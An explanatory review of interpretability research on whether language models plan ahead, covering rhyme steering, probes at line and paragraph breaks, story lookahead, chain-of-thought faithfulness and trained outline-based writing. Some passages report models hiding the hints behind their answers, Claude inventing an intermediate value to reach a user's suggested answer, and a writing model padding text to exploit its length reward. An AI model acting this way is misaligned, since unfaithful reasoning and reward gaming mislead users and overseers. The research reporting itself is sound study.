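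Some matches will occur by chance, since many lines of verse can end in "night" or "light". Maar and colleagues therefore compared the result with how often words from the other rhyme groups appeared. All 23 models scored above this baseline. Steered lines also led to their new rhyme about as reliably as ordinary lines led to theirs.

Part of this effect may come from the poem's subject. A first line that ends in "night" is often about darkness, and a second line about darkness may well suggest "light", whether or not the model had already chosen a rhyme. Steering reduces this problem because the first line stays the same, but the steering direction could also encode some of the subject. The test shows that the line makes its rhyme word more likely, but not when the model chose that word.

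Hanna and Ameisen got a more negative result with Qwen-3 models. They generated 985 first lines and had the models complete them. The 14B model produced a proper rhyme about 60% of the time. The researchers then weakened the features for the original sound at the end of the first line and strengthened those for a different sound. The 8B and 14B models switched to the new rhyme in up to about 40% of cases. The words between the first line and the rhyme also changed more than random sampling would explain.

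But the new words might not make the new rhyme any easier to reach. To check, the researchers removed the last word from the original second line and from the steered one, then had the model finish both while they kept steering it towards the new rhyme. The model reached that rhyme about equally often from either line, so the changed wording didn't clearly prepare for it.

The two studies used different tests and got different results for the same model, Qwen3 14B. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so only the words of the second line could point to the rhyme. In Hanna and Ameisen's test, the model could still attend to the first line, where the steering kept supplying the new sound. It could end either line with the new rhyme, which would hide a slight preference in the wording.

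The most likely explanation is that Qwen-3's wording favours the rhyme a little, but not enough to matter when the model can look the rhyme up. Hanna and Ameisen saw small differences in the expected direction in the larger models.

### Looking back instead of planning

Hanna and Ameisen's circuits for the larger Qwen-3 models suggest how a model can rhyme without planning the line. The rhyme has little influence on most of the second line. Towards the end, features that signal the approaching end of a line of poetry become active. They direct attention to the end of the first line, and attention brings the sound of its last word forward. In one couplet, the first line ended in "stayed" and Qwen-3 14B finished the second with "shadows laid".

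When the researchers activated the end-of-line features too early, most of the models rhymed more than two words too soon. Some lines contained several rhymes, such as "Beneath the gray lay stray". When the researchers suppressed these features, the models successfully rhymed under 20% of the couplets they had originally rhymed correctly.

This makes it hard to interpret steering at the last word of the first line. If the model looks up that word's sound when it needs a rhyme, changing the sound there will change the rhyme even though the model has no plan, much as editing the line to end in a different word would. So a successful change of rhyme doesn't distinguish planning from improvising, though Maar and colleagues treat it as evidence of forward planning, in which an early representation causes a later word.

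Gemma2 9B seems to do something in between. Maar and colleagues found two attention heads (separate attention operations within a layer) that carry much of the rhyme information. In four couplets, changing only these two heads reproduced 59% to 93% of steering's effect on the choice between two continuations. The heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but usually influence the wording only near the end of the second line. In one couplet, steering changed "enduring every trick" to "enduring sun and rain". The word "sun" sets up "rain" two words later, so the model looks ahead, though only a little.

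Hanna and Ameisen found hints of similar short plans in Qwen-3, such as a feature for "night" that is active before the model writes "in the night". They boosted such features while the models continued simple children's stories. In one story, this changed "saw a cat" to "saw a cat in the night". But even in the 14B model, only about 10% of the outputs contained the planned word, adapted their wording to fit it and made sense.

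The smaller Gemma-2-2B completed the carrot couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". Features for "habit" influenced the output only when the model was about to write that word, so *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* classes this as improvisation. The method looks for features that stand for a particular later word, so it wouldn't count a plan to end on a certain sound, though Maar and colleagues would.

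Large models also look things up when they must reach a particular end point. *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks* (Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen, 2026) tested Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, with prompts such as "Write a 10-word sentence ending in the word 'telescope'". When the requested length was ten words or fewer, almost every sentence had exactly the right length.

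Three attention heads in layer 18 track how close the sentence is to its target length. They attend to the token right after the number in the prompt, and their combined output grows as the sentence nears the target. When the researchers replaced the hidden state at that token with one from a prompt asking for a shorter sentence, the final word became much more likely at the point where the shorter sentence would end. The user supplied both the length and the last word, so the model could get them from the prompt as it wrote and didn't have to choose a goal of its own.

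The same heads can also use a length that the prompt never states. Dunefsky and colleagues gave the model several random strings of equal length. It stored the length at the closing mark of each string and used it to predict where the next one would end. So Llama-3.1-70B can work out something useful, store it at a boundary in the text and retrieve it later. This result doesn't show whether it does the same with rhymes.

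### What the line break contains

The line break is a better place to look for a stored plan than the rhyming word before it, because the line break has no sound of its own. If changing the hidden state at the line break changes the rhyme, the model must have stored information there and used it later.

Ma and Rui looked for such information in Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 models with 0.6 to 70 billion weights by training probes to predict the last word of the second line. In the largest model of each family, a probe on the line break did better than one on the first token of the second line. In Gemma-3, the gap grew from 11 points out of 100 in the 1B model to 38 in the 27B model. In the smaller Qwen3 and Llama-3 models, the gap was too small to distinguish from zero.

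They also ran a control on 1,200 passages of ordinary text from the Pile, a large public collection. The probes predicted tokens less accurately the further ahead they were. At eight tokens ahead, about the average distance from the line break to the rhyme, the probes did no better than a guess based on word frequency. So the rhyme results don't mean that models generally represent the exact word they will write eight tokens later. The control provides little evidence about broader plans, because a model could represent a paragraph's topic without representing its exact words in advance.

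To find out whether the models used the information, Ma and Rui paired first lines that differed in their last word, such as "doom" and "dread". They ran the model on one line and replaced the hidden states at a single token with those from the other. When they put states from the "dread" line into the "doom" line, one second line ended in "a creaking bed". The table gives the share of second lines that rhymed with the other first line when they replaced the states in every layer at once.

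| Model | Changed at the last word | Changed at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3 14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 1B | 37% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |
| Llama-3 1B | 59% | 2% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3 70B | 75% | 2% |

Only Gemma-3 27B made much use of the line break. When Ma and Rui changed one layer at a time, the last word controlled the rhyme in the early layers. Around layer 30 its influence dropped and the line break's rose, peaking at 63% at layer 33. They used only five pairs of prompts, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 48% to 78%. Even 48% is far above the results for the other models, and a larger steering experiment gave the same result for the biggest model in each family. Qwen3 32B and Llama-3 70B are further examples of models that don't seem to use information a probe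 can read in them.

In Gemma-3 27B, five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 are mainly responsible for moving the rhyme to the line break. When Ma and Rui changed only what these heads carried from the last word to the line break, 57% of the second lines took the new rhyme, which was 90% of the peak effect. Changing the top three heads together, or randomly chosen heads, had almost no effect.

An experiment by Maar and colleagues on the same model suggests that it normally uses the information at the line break, and doesn't only respond when information is inserted there. The model still rhymed well when they blocked attention to either the last word of the first line or the line break, but not when they blocked both. It therefore seems to have two sources for the rhyme, either of which is enough.

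Even so, the line break might contain only the rhyme sound, not a word the model has chosen. Ma and Rui counted rhymes but didn't test whether the words between the line break and the rhyme prepared for it. Maar and colleagues tried to separate sound from word by steering the model, at the line break, toward one of two rhyming words, "night" or "light". This changed how often the target word appeared by at most 20% in Gemma2 9B and 50% in Gemma3 27B.

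The larger model therefore seems to represent something more specific than a sound at the line break. But the researchers derived the steering direction from first lines that strongly suggested one of the two words, so the direction could reflect the subject of those lines. The evidence that Claude had chosen "rabbit" is stronger, because suppressing that word changed the structure of the line.

### How much depends on size?

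Within a family of models, larger ones usually show more signs of planning. In the Qwen3 family, larger models are better at choosing "an" and at switching rhymes. Some of this improvement reflects ordinary competence rather than planning. Qwen3 0.6B hardly rhymes, so changing its hidden states is unlikely to give it a new rhyme, whether or not it plans.

Hanna and Ameisen suggest that planning is hard to learn. A model has to represent the later word and also learn how that word should affect the ones before it, and this effect differs from task to task. Training may therefore produce planning only after easier ways of reducing the model's error run out. A larger model has more capacity for such specialised abilities.

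Size is a poor guide to planning across model families, however. Llama-3 70B has more than twice as many weights as Gemma-3 27B but doesn't use the line break for rhymes. Maar and colleagues found that steering at the line break worked well in Gemma2 9B, while Ma and Rui found no effect in Gemma-3 12B, which is newer and larger. Gemma treats a comma and a line break as two tokens, while Qwen and Llama combine them into one. This difference can't fully explain the results, because the smaller Gemma-3 models also keep them separate.

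Later training seems to matter too, but the evidence is mixed. Maar and colleagues generally found more planning in models with further training as assistants than in their base versions. Base Gemma-2-2B solved all 11 programming tasks in which the assistant version improvised, but only 7 of the 13 in which the assistant version planned. In one failure, the base model had features for both a correct and an incorrect formula, and suppressing the incorrect one led it to the right answer. But the planned tasks may just have been harder. In Hanna and Ameisen's tests, the base Qwen-3 models were slightly better than the assistant versions at choosing "an" but worse at choosing "is".

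These studies reveal little about the largest current models. The biggest model in the rhyme experiments has 70 billion weights, and Hanna and Ameisen traced circuits only in models with up to 14 billion. Open models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3 are much larger. The evidence on Claude Opus 4.6 comes from the same short carrot couplet.

Planning increased with model size within Qwen-3, so it is plausible that much larger models plan further ahead, but the result for Llama-3 70B is a reason not to assume this. Hanna and Ameisen kept their tasks simple because Qwen-3 models with up to 14 billion weights struggle with more complex planning. Those models rarely planned several words ahead, but such planning may be more common in models that can handle harder tasks.

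## Does any plan cover a whole argument?

The internal plans researchers have found so far cover a word, a phrase or a line of verse. An essay's argument runs to hundreds or thousands of words, and no single word can stand for it the way "rabbit" stands for the end of a line. Nobody seems to have found an internal plan on that scale, but researchers have looked for plans longer than a line in paragraphs, stories and written reasoning.

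### Reading the next paragraph

Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) tried in *ParaScopes* to recover a whole paragraph from the hidden states at the paragraph break before it. They mainly used Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta, and had it write a million texts, with about ten million paragraphs in total.

They decoded these states in two ways. In the first, activation patching, they copied the states into a run whose prompt contained only a paragraph break and let the model continue writing. The second used SONAR, a separate program that compresses a passage into 1,024 numbers and can expand them back into text. They trained a linear map from the hidden states to SONAR's numbers for the coming paragraph, then used SONAR to turn the map's output into text.

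They then compared the decoded paragraph with the one the model had written. The first column below is a similarity score, out of 1, from a program that compares meanings. The other two are based on GPT-4o-mini's judgments.

| Source of the new paragraph | Similarity | Related subject or closer | Shared details with some supporting facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copied hidden states | 0.43 | 43% | 15% |
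| Hidden states decoded by SONAR | 0.55 | 76% | 3% |
| Full preceding text | 0.82 | 99% | 79% |

A blank run, with nothing copied in, had a similarity of 0.20 and produced text on a related subject 4% of the time. Giving the blank run the first five tokens of the real paragraph raised similarity to 0.50. So the hidden states at the break carry about as much information about the paragraph as its first five tokens do, which is enough to identify the subject fairly well but not the details.

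The blank run is a weak baseline because it has no information about the essay. Most paragraphs in an essay about pumpkins are about pumpkins, so a decoder could score well just by detecting the essay's subject. The prompts also gave the model a title and a list of topics to cover.

A further experiment with Gemma 2 9B partly avoids this problem. The model wrote 20 pairs of paragraphs on unrelated topics, such as blockchain followed by ancient Mayan architecture, and the researchers copied hidden states from tokens around the break. Text generated from states before the break had a similarity of 0.12 to the second paragraph, compared with 0.48 for states at the break and 0.65 for states after it. The states at the break therefore contain information about the coming paragraph that isn't just the subject so far. But the topics were assigned in advance, so the model could look up the second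 one in its prompt when it reached the break. Pochinkov and colleagues describe the behaviour as myopic, with the plan forming just in time.

They also tried to decode an outline of the whole text from the hidden states at the end of the prompt. The decoded outline matched the subject at least moderately in 54% of cases, but shared even minimal details in only 24%. Since the prompt named the subject, matching it is weak evidence of an outline. A 3B model is also a poor choice for finding one, and the researchers acknowledge they haven't shown that the model uses any of the decoded information.

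### Plans and habits

Pochinkov distinguishes explicit steering, in which a model represents some later state of the text and works towards it, from implicit steering, in which it follows well-learned formulas from each step to the next without representing where they lead. If something diverts the text, a model with an explicit plan should return to the same ending, whereas a model following formulas should continue wherever they lead from the new position. Pochinkov thought the evidence for explicit planning in Llama 3.2 3B was weak, and the evidence for implicit steering relatively strong.

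A model without a plan could also pass this test by attending to the title and returning to its subject. Models can also structure essays out of habit. When Kim and colleagues prompted the models for more varied essays on the *New York Times* debates, or assigned them a position, the essays kept much the same structure. About 89% of their paragraphs were still argumentation, compared with 72% for human writers, who mixed in more explanation and narrative. If an essay has the same structure whatever its thesis, that structure probably comes from the weights, and the model needn't represent the ending of this particular essay to produce it.

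### A few events ahead

Stories are a better place to look for explicit plans, because the prompt doesn't have to contain the plot. In *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026) gave four open models with 24 to 32 billion weights the prompt "Write a long story" and collected 500 stories from each. They used another language model to pick out the main events, about twelve per story, and label them by what changed: a character's mind, a relationship or the outside world. An event could have several labels. They then used linear probes at the end of each event to try to predict the labels of later events.

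The score is average precision, which is 1 for a perfect predictor. For OLMo, the probes scored 0.70 on the next event, while guessing based only on how common each label is would score 0.47. In all four models, the probes beat this baseline for at least four events ahead, which is about a third of an average story.

Jung and colleagues then added a comparison missing from both ParaScopes and Dong and colleagues' work on predicting a response before it begins. They trained predictors on the text of the story so far, without the hidden states. For OLMo's next event, the better of the two main text predictors scored 0.61, so the hidden states did hold some extra information. From the second event on, the hidden states had no reliable advantage over the text in any of the models. Someone reading a story that has just introduced a quarrel, for example, can guess from the text alone that it will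 probably return to the relationship.

They also steered OLMo towards or away from social events, meaning events that change a relationship. At the second-highest strength, steering towards social events raised their share by 17 percentage points, and steering away lowered it by 24. The same method didn't work on Gemma 4, although its probes were the most accurate. The researchers steered at every token from the end of the prompt onwards, so the result shows that they could make each new event more social, but not that OLMo had settled on a later event and was leading up to it.

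### Conclusions that come before the reasoning

The closest evidence about arguments comes from chain-of-thought reasoning, where the conclusion is usually a short answer at the end. In an early experiment, Turpin and colleagues (2023) found that models rationalised the answer that a prompt nudged them towards.

Much of the later work tests whether models mention the hint that influenced their answer. Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that DeepSeek-R1, which learned to reason through reinforcement learning, described the hint's influence 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without that training. Chen and colleagues (2025) found that models mentioned the hint they had used in less than 20% of cases. In *Lie to Me* (2026), the rate varied widely with the kind of hint. Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged 96% of the hints about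 how a grader would mark the answer, but only 24% of those that appealed to sycophancy. A model that leaves out the hint may well have started from its conclusion, but these tests measure what it discloses, and a model could also settle on an answer early and accurately explain why.

*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models without nudges, on 4,834 pairs of opposite questions, where the right answer to one is yes and to the other no. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered that the Ajay River in India isn't south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina, because the two are in different hemispheres. When asked whether the salt flat is south of the river, it also answered no in 126 of 200 runs. In one of those runs, the reason it gave was that "south of" has no useful meaning for places on different continents.

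By a fairly strict criterion, GPT-4o-mini was inconsistent in this way on 13% of the pairs, DeepSeek-R1 on 0.37% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning on 0.04%. Most likely, a model is biased towards yes or no on a certain type of question and then writes reasons to match. Arcuschin and colleagues concede that the wording might instead affect which facts the model recalls, but they used probes to detect part of the bias in the hidden states before the reasoning began.

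In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested whether such early answers have any effect. They used five small Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 models and four kinds of yes-or-no question, such as whether a sentence about sport is plausible. They applied a probe to the hidden state at the colon after "Let's think step by step", the last token before the reasoning. They scored the probe by its chance of rating a random "yes" case above a random "no" case, so guessing gives 0.5. The score was above 0.9 in 14 of the 20 combinations of model and task.

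They then steered along the probe's direction as the models wrote. This often reversed the answer, and more reliably than steering in random directions did. Sometimes the reasons changed too. In one example, the model originally gave a true premise and the right answer. After steering, it stated that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and drew the conclusion that follows. In other cases, the premises stayed true but the conclusion didn't follow from them.

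The Messi example looks like an internal plan in the full sense, with a conclusion that shapes the sentences leading up to it, but it could also be ordinary reasoning from a false premise. Cox and colleagues suspect that their direction represents a general concept such as "plausible". If steering makes the link between Messi and basketball seem plausible, the model could state the false premise first and then draw the conclusion from it. The cases where the conclusion doesn't follow suggest that this isn't the full explanation, but the researchers were also steering when the model wrote its answer, so they may have pushed the answer directly.

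The early answers weren't fixed either. When the researchers replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis, the answer changed at most 20% of the time in 18 of the 20 combinations. But when they replaced it with reasoning for the opposite answer, every model changed its answer more than half the time on one of the tasks, spotting anachronisms. Steering had little effect in the one reasoning model they tried.

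### When the answer isn't there yet

When a model has to work out a problem, the conclusion seems to be missing at the start. Cox and colleagues' probe was weakest on logical deduction, the task where written reasoning helped most. Reasoning raised Gemma 2 9B's accuracy on logical deduction from 65% to 90% but barely changed its accuracy on anachronisms. The probe scored 0.88 on logical deduction and 0.999 on anachronisms.

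Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, found a sharper contrast over 12 tasks. They trained probes on Qwen3-32B and on a smaller Qwen model that they had trained on the tasks with reinforcement learning. In one task, the model counts the occurrences of a given digit in a sequence, using its chain of thought, and then says whether the total is even or odd. The probe gave the smaller model's eventual answer a probability of 0.51 after the second-to-last count, which is about chance, and 0.97 after the last count.

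This task is an extreme case, because the last digit can always reverse the answer. On questions about common sense and general knowledge, probes detected a signal about the answer within the first few tokens, but it was less accurate than the answer the model gave when it had to reply without reasoning. Xu and colleagues interpret this signal as a vague impression of the answer, not the result of steps planned in advance. They also found that probes could predict the length of the reasoning mainly on tasks where it depends on the length of the input. This supports the suspicion that Dong and colleagues' probes for length were partly detecting information about the question.

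These results are reasonably consistent. A model can have its conclusion ready before it starts to argue if it could have answered without arguing, but when it has to work the answer out, the conclusion appears near the end of that work.

An opinion essay is probably more like the first case. All five models in Kim and colleagues' study took the same position on cleanliness, and they may well have been planning to reach it from the first word. Such a plan would cover the conclusion but leave open which reasons to give, in what order, and what to concede.

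### Working backwards from a suggested answer

The Anthropic researchers who traced Claude's carrot couplet also traced a case where the conclusion determined a step in the argument. They gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem that required multiplying the cosine of 23,423 by five. Claude can't work out this cosine directly. The researchers added to the prompt that the user had worked the problem out by hand and got 4.

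Claude wrote that the cosine was about 0.8 and that multiplying it by five gave 4. In the attribution graph, features for the user's 4 and for the coming multiplication by five fed into features for dividing 4 by 5, which produced the 0.8. When the researchers suppressed the features for 4, for 5 or for the division, Claude's output shifted away from 0.8. When they changed the user's answer, Claude changed its steps to arrive at the new answer.

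For comparison, they gave Claude a problem that involved the square root of 0.64, which it can compute. Claude found the root properly and reached the right answer whatever the user suggested, though it sometimes second-guessed itself.

The cosine problem meets the main requirement for backward planning, because Claude had a target answer that caused it to write an earlier step leading to that answer. The problem is also closer to an argument than a rhyme is, since 0.8 supports 4 as a premise supports a conclusion. But the user supplied the 4, which stayed in the prompt the whole time. Claude only had to work out how to reach it, much like a model that gets its thesis from the user.

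Working backwards was the right way to find the path on the star graphs, because the links were given and the model could only use those that existed. Here nothing constrained the missing link, so Claude wrote down whatever value would complete the chain. A model that picks its evidence this way will write an essay that sticks closely to its thesis but may be wrong throughout, so having a plan doesn't guarantee sound reasoning.

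### Fluent text without the unspoken concepts

Anthropic's later work with the Jacobian lens, a tool that lists the words a hidden state inclines a model to write, offers a hint of a plan longer than a sentence. As Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lens showed "halfway" and "done". A writer who knows that an essay is half finished must have some idea of its length, and a model could track its progress to decide when to start concluding.

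One count to five is weak evidence, however. The prompt stated the end point, so "halfway" may show only that Claude compared its position with a number in the text, as Llama did when it wrote sentences of a requested length. The researchers present the words to illustrate what the lens can detect. Words like "halfway" would be evidence of a plan for an essay only if they tracked an ending that the prompt had not specified.

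*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also reports a broader experiment, which removes much of what the lens can read. At each token, in a band of layers, the researchers deleted the ten most active lens directions from the hidden state. They kept the directions for the model's ten most likely next tokens, to remove unspoken concepts without blocking the word the model was about to write. They used three strengths of suppression, which covered different ranges of layers.

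On questions that require an unstated intermediate step, like the one about the spider's legs, accuracy fell from nearly perfect to near zero at the heaviest setting. At most positions in ordinary text, the model's predictions changed much less. Over 14 tasks, the results divided roughly like this:

| Little or no loss, even at the heaviest setting | Fell well below the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 |
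|---|---|
| Multiple-choice knowledge questions | Questions with an unstated step |
| Finding an answer in a passage | Summarising |
| Judging sentiment | Writing a sonnet |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | Translation |
| Picking the odd one out | Analogies, trivia and deciphering a simple code |

The model's performance on school maths problems held up much better when it could write out its steps than when it had to answer at once. The researchers suggest that the written steps stored information the model would otherwise have had to keep in its hidden states.

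The critics of GPT-3 were therefore right that fluency doesn't require a guiding idea. With the unspoken concepts removed, the model still wrote grammatical and plausible text, but where its prediction had depended on working out something like the topic of a clinical paper, it tended to write a generic continuation. Some kinds of consistency survive as well. In a related test, the researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the hidden states while Claude was working on a Spanish passage. When asked for a famous author in the passage's language, Claude named Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked to. It seems that Claude can keep writing in a language without relying on the concept the lens reads.

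The same results count against the stronger claim that a model never has a guiding idea. Summaries and sonnets got much worse, so the unspoken concepts normally contribute to them. It is less clear what they contribute, because the suppression removes the subject, the mood and any intermediate results along with any plan, and losing any of these could make a sonnet worse. The suppression also leaves most of the hidden state in place, since the part the lens can read never accounts for more than a tenth of the variation. A plan could survive in the rest. Suppression reduced the quality of ordinary stories only slightly, but that test used a milder version that covered fewer layers.

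The lens also suggests that a model can't represent a long list of separate points at one token. As Claude read a list of unrelated words, only about six of them appeared in the lens at once, and only one or two in any single layer. When a list moved from animals to colours, the animals disappeared from the lens within a few words. An argument with five distinct points might not fit, at least in the form the lens detects. But the model could store the points at earlier tokens and retrieve each one when needed.

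### A twist that needs preparing

Except in poetry, nobody seems to have changed a planned thesis, outline or ending inside a model and checked whether the text leading up to it changed. Jung and colleagues came closest, but they altered the mix of events rather than a particular outcome.

Essays are poorly suited to this experiment because most state their thesis in the first paragraph, and the model can then keep to the thesis by attending to it. A story with a late twist would work better, such as Bachmann and Nagarajan's, in which Bob betrays a friend and turns out to be a double agent.

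Researchers could collect stories of this kind from prompts that don't mention spies, with written reasoning turned off so that the model can't note down the twist in advance. They would look for a representation of the double agent at a paragraph break before the betrayal and replace it, at that token alone, with another explanation, such as someone blackmailing Bob. If the model had planned the twist, the betrayal itself should change, and Bob might get a threatening letter in the scene before. If the model writes betrayals first and explains them afterwards, as Bachmann and Nagarajan suspect, the betrayal should stay the same.

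That would extend the two conditions Hanna and Ameisen set for planning from a few words to several pages. To rule out simpler explanations, the researchers would need to make the same change at other tokens and try random directions of the same size. They would also need to check that readers couldn't guess the twist from the opening. Finally, they could cut the ending from both versions and ask a second model to write one. If the clues prepare for the twist, the second model should choose blackmail more often for the altered story.

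A clear success would be strong evidence of a long plan, but a failure would be hard to interpret. "Double agent" is more than one token, so the basic Jacobian lens might miss it. The model could also hold the idea at several positions at once, as Gemma-3 27B seems to do with rhymes, and then changing it at only one position would have no effect.

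## Does a written plan keep a text on course?

Nobody seems to have found an internal plan for a whole essay, but a model can write a plan down before it starts. The plan is then available to every layer at every later token. The model, another program or a person can also check the plan and change it before the model writes the essay.

Take an essay against school uniforms. The model might begin with this outline:

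1. Thesis: schools should not require uniforms.
2. Uniforms cost families money, because children need ordinary clothes as well.
3. There is little evidence that uniforms improve behaviour.
4. Concession: uniforms make differences in wealth less visible. But a simple dress code would do much the same.
5. Conclusion: replace uniforms with a dress code.

The essay is most likely to go wrong in the fourth paragraph. That paragraph needs a few sentences in favour of uniforms, and another sentence in favour would be a plausible continuation. With the outline in its context, the model can look up the next topic, dress codes.

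The outline also lets the ending affect the beginning. Because the conclusion recommends a dress code, the introduction should object only to compulsory uniforms, not to all rules about clothes. A model with no plan that objected to all such rules would run into the conflict only when it wrote the conclusion, and by then it could no longer change the introduction.

The causes of drift remain, however, because the outline still competes for attention with thousands of later tokens. A program can reduce this problem by repeating the relevant line of the outline just before each paragraph.

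### Outlines for stories

In early systems, a program around the model managed the plan. Re3 (2022) prompted a language model repeatedly to keep the necessary context in view. Detailed Outline Control, or DOC (2023), kept the story closer to its outline. *Planning Beyond Text* (2026) argues that such systems work in sequence, so a logical error in an early step spreads to later ones, and that a rigid outline makes complex revisions difficult.

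Better outlines don't reliably produce better texts either. Song (2026), in *A Multi-Framework Comparison of Outline Stages in Long-Form Generation with LLMs*, compared four outline-based systems with three simpler methods. All seven ran on the same DeepSeek model and had to work from an existing text. Systems with more faithful outlines tended to write more relevant and coherent texts, but the correlation was moderate (about 0.45 to 0.58).

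The simplest method, a single request with no outline, scored 6.07 and 6.70 out of 10 on two sets of criteria. Three of the four outline-based systems scored lower on both. The fourth, SuperWriter, scored higher on the first set (6.50) and slightly lower on the second (6.61). This is weak evidence against outlines, because Song evaluated the writing on only six samples, the model judged its own work, and some of the systems ran with important parts switched off.

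### Learning to plan before writing

Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *LongWriter-Zero*, used reinforcement learning to train a model that plans for itself. They started from Qwen2.5-32B and gave it real users' requests for long texts. For each request, the model wrote a group of answers, and training made the better answers in the group more likely. Three rewards determined which answers were better:

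- **Length:** Another model estimated a suitable range, such as 2,700 to 3,300 words for a 3,000-word essay. An answer within the range scored 1, and a shorter one scored its length divided by the lower limit, so 1,350 words would score 0.5. Answers above the range also lost points.
- **Quality:** A reward model, trained on human preferences between pairs of texts, scored qualities such as fluency and coherence.
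- **Format:** The output had to contain one thinking section followed by one answer, and it lost points for repetition.

The researchers put the three rewards on a common scale and gave them equal weight. None of the rewards scored the plan itself, so training could improve the plan only through its effect on the finished text.

The prompt told the model to use the thinking section to plan, choose a style and review its work. For comparison, the researchers trained another version to answer directly. The thinking version did worse at first, while it was learning the format, but later overtook the direct one. The researchers also trained a thinking version from a model that had received further pretraining, mostly on books.

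| Version | WritingBench (out of 10) | Arena-Write (Elo rating) |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 8.04 | 668 |
| Thinking first | 8.12 | 1,221 |
| Thinking first, after further pretraining | 8.69 | 1,447 |

Thinking helped much more on Arena-Write than on WritingBench. On WritingBench, where a judge model scores each text separately, it raised the score by only 1%. On Arena-Write, where a judge compares each text with those of other models, the gap was 553 points, which on the usual Elo formula means that the thinking version would win about 96% of direct comparisons. Comparing texts in pairs can magnify a small but consistent advantage. However, the judge was Qwen2.5-72B, which was also the basis for the quality reward, so both may have given high scores to the same features.

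Neither test counts contradictions, and one of the examples that Wu and colleagues published contains an obvious one. Asked for a 400-word ghost story, the model planned to make the ghost the narrator's mother, who had died giving birth to the narrator. In the story, the narrator remembers her "rocking me to sleep while she hummed lullabies", but the next paragraph says that she died in childbirth. The plan included a reminder to check for logical inconsistencies, but the model wrote it before the story and never went back to check.

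The model also learned to exploit the rewards. It sometimes repeated passages in slightly different words to reach the target length, or added sophisticated-sounding terms that the text didn't need.

### Planning without checking

The missing check in the ghost story seems typical. In *R2-Write*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared Qwen3 and DeepSeek reasoning models with counterparts that answered directly. Thinking raised scores on two writing tests by only 0.3% to 1.2%, about the same as LongWriter-Zero's gain on WritingBench, but it roughly doubled or tripled scores on AIME, a maths competition. The models often checked their answers and abandoned bad approaches when solving maths problems, but when writing they mostly set subgoals and did very little checking or backtracking.

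The researchers then taught Qwen3-8B to revise. To create examples, they had one model write a draft and another criticise it. The first model restated the criticism as its own thoughts and wrote a new version. The researchers kept only revisions that improved the score and trained Qwen3-8B on 3,000 of these examples. They next used reinforcement learning, giving each passage of reflection a reward of +1 if it identified a real problem and proposed a suitable solution that the final text carried out, and −1 otherwise.

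Qwen3-8B's score on WritingBench rose from 71.84 out of 100 to 80.71 after training on the examples, and to 83.80 after reinforcement learning. Another version, trained only on the final texts from the same examples, scored 76.70. So the final texts account for a little over half of the first gain, and the record of how to revise probably accounts for most of the rest.

Most of this improvement had little to do with losing the thread. About 70% of the helpful revisions on WritingBench improved general quality, such as clarity or depth, while 20% corrected errors of fact or logic. Such corrections made up 35% on research reports, where the model could compare its text with source material.

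### When the text departs from the plan

A model can also write a detailed plan and then not follow it. Zierstek, Batelic and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-Level Book-Writing Capability*, trained a model with 14 billion weights to write whole novels. They summarised about 6,000 public-domain books by scene, then by chapter, then as a whole. The model learned to work in reverse, expanding a short request into increasingly detailed plans and then into the full text. The plans made up 39% of the tokens in the training data.

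For 360 new requests, the researchers rated how closely each chapter followed its own plan. The average fell from 73.1% for the first chapter to 65.4% for the second and 50.8% for the last one they evaluated. These percentages come from a scale of 1 to 7, so 50.8% means a rating of about 4, not that half the planned events took place. The first chapter had an advantage because the model planned it separately and in closer connection with the plan for the book, but the scores generally kept falling after the second chapter.

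The model seemed to keep attending to its plans as it wrote. Roughly half of its attention went to material before the current chapter, and it attended strongly to the plans even in a later chapter. In one first chapter, attention to the rules of the story's world rose when the text turned to alliances and rivalries between factions. But attention shows only where information could have come from, not whether it affected the words. Some of the attention to earlier material may also have gone to the start of the text, which attracts a lot of attention in other models but contributes very little.

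For original stories, the short preview scored 93.7% for following the user's request, but the book plan scored only 54.2% for following the preview. A novel could therefore follow its plan and still not be what the user asked for.

*Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?* (2026) measures adherence as the share of the plan's still-necessary steps that an agent completes before it runs out of actions. An agent can therefore score low without departing from its plan, if it reaches the action limit too early.

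A text can also match its plan even if the plan didn't shape it. Models sometimes settle on a conclusion before they write out their reasoning, and an outline could likewise list reasons that had nothing to do with the choice of thesis. Anyone can test whether a written plan influences the text by editing the plan, even with a closed model like Claude. If someone replaced the concession about wealth in the uniforms outline with one about safety, and the fourth paragraph still discussed wealth, then that line of the outline wasn't controlling the paragraph.

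### Building the plan into the model

Some researchers have changed the model itself so that it doesn't have to write its plan out. Fofadiya (2025), in *Idea-Gated Transformers*, added a second output to Mistral-7B, an open model. It predicts which words will appear somewhere in the next 20 tokens, in any order, and these predictions adjust the ordinary scores for the next token:

$$z_{\text{final}} = z_{\text{token}} + \max(0.5 \ln p_{\text{idea}},\, -2)$$

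Here $p_{\text{idea}}$ is the predicted probability that a word will appear soon. If it is 50% for "wings" and 1% for "Batman", the score of "wings" falls by 0.35 and that of "Batman" by 2, the maximum. The odds of "wings" over "Batman" then rise about fivefold.

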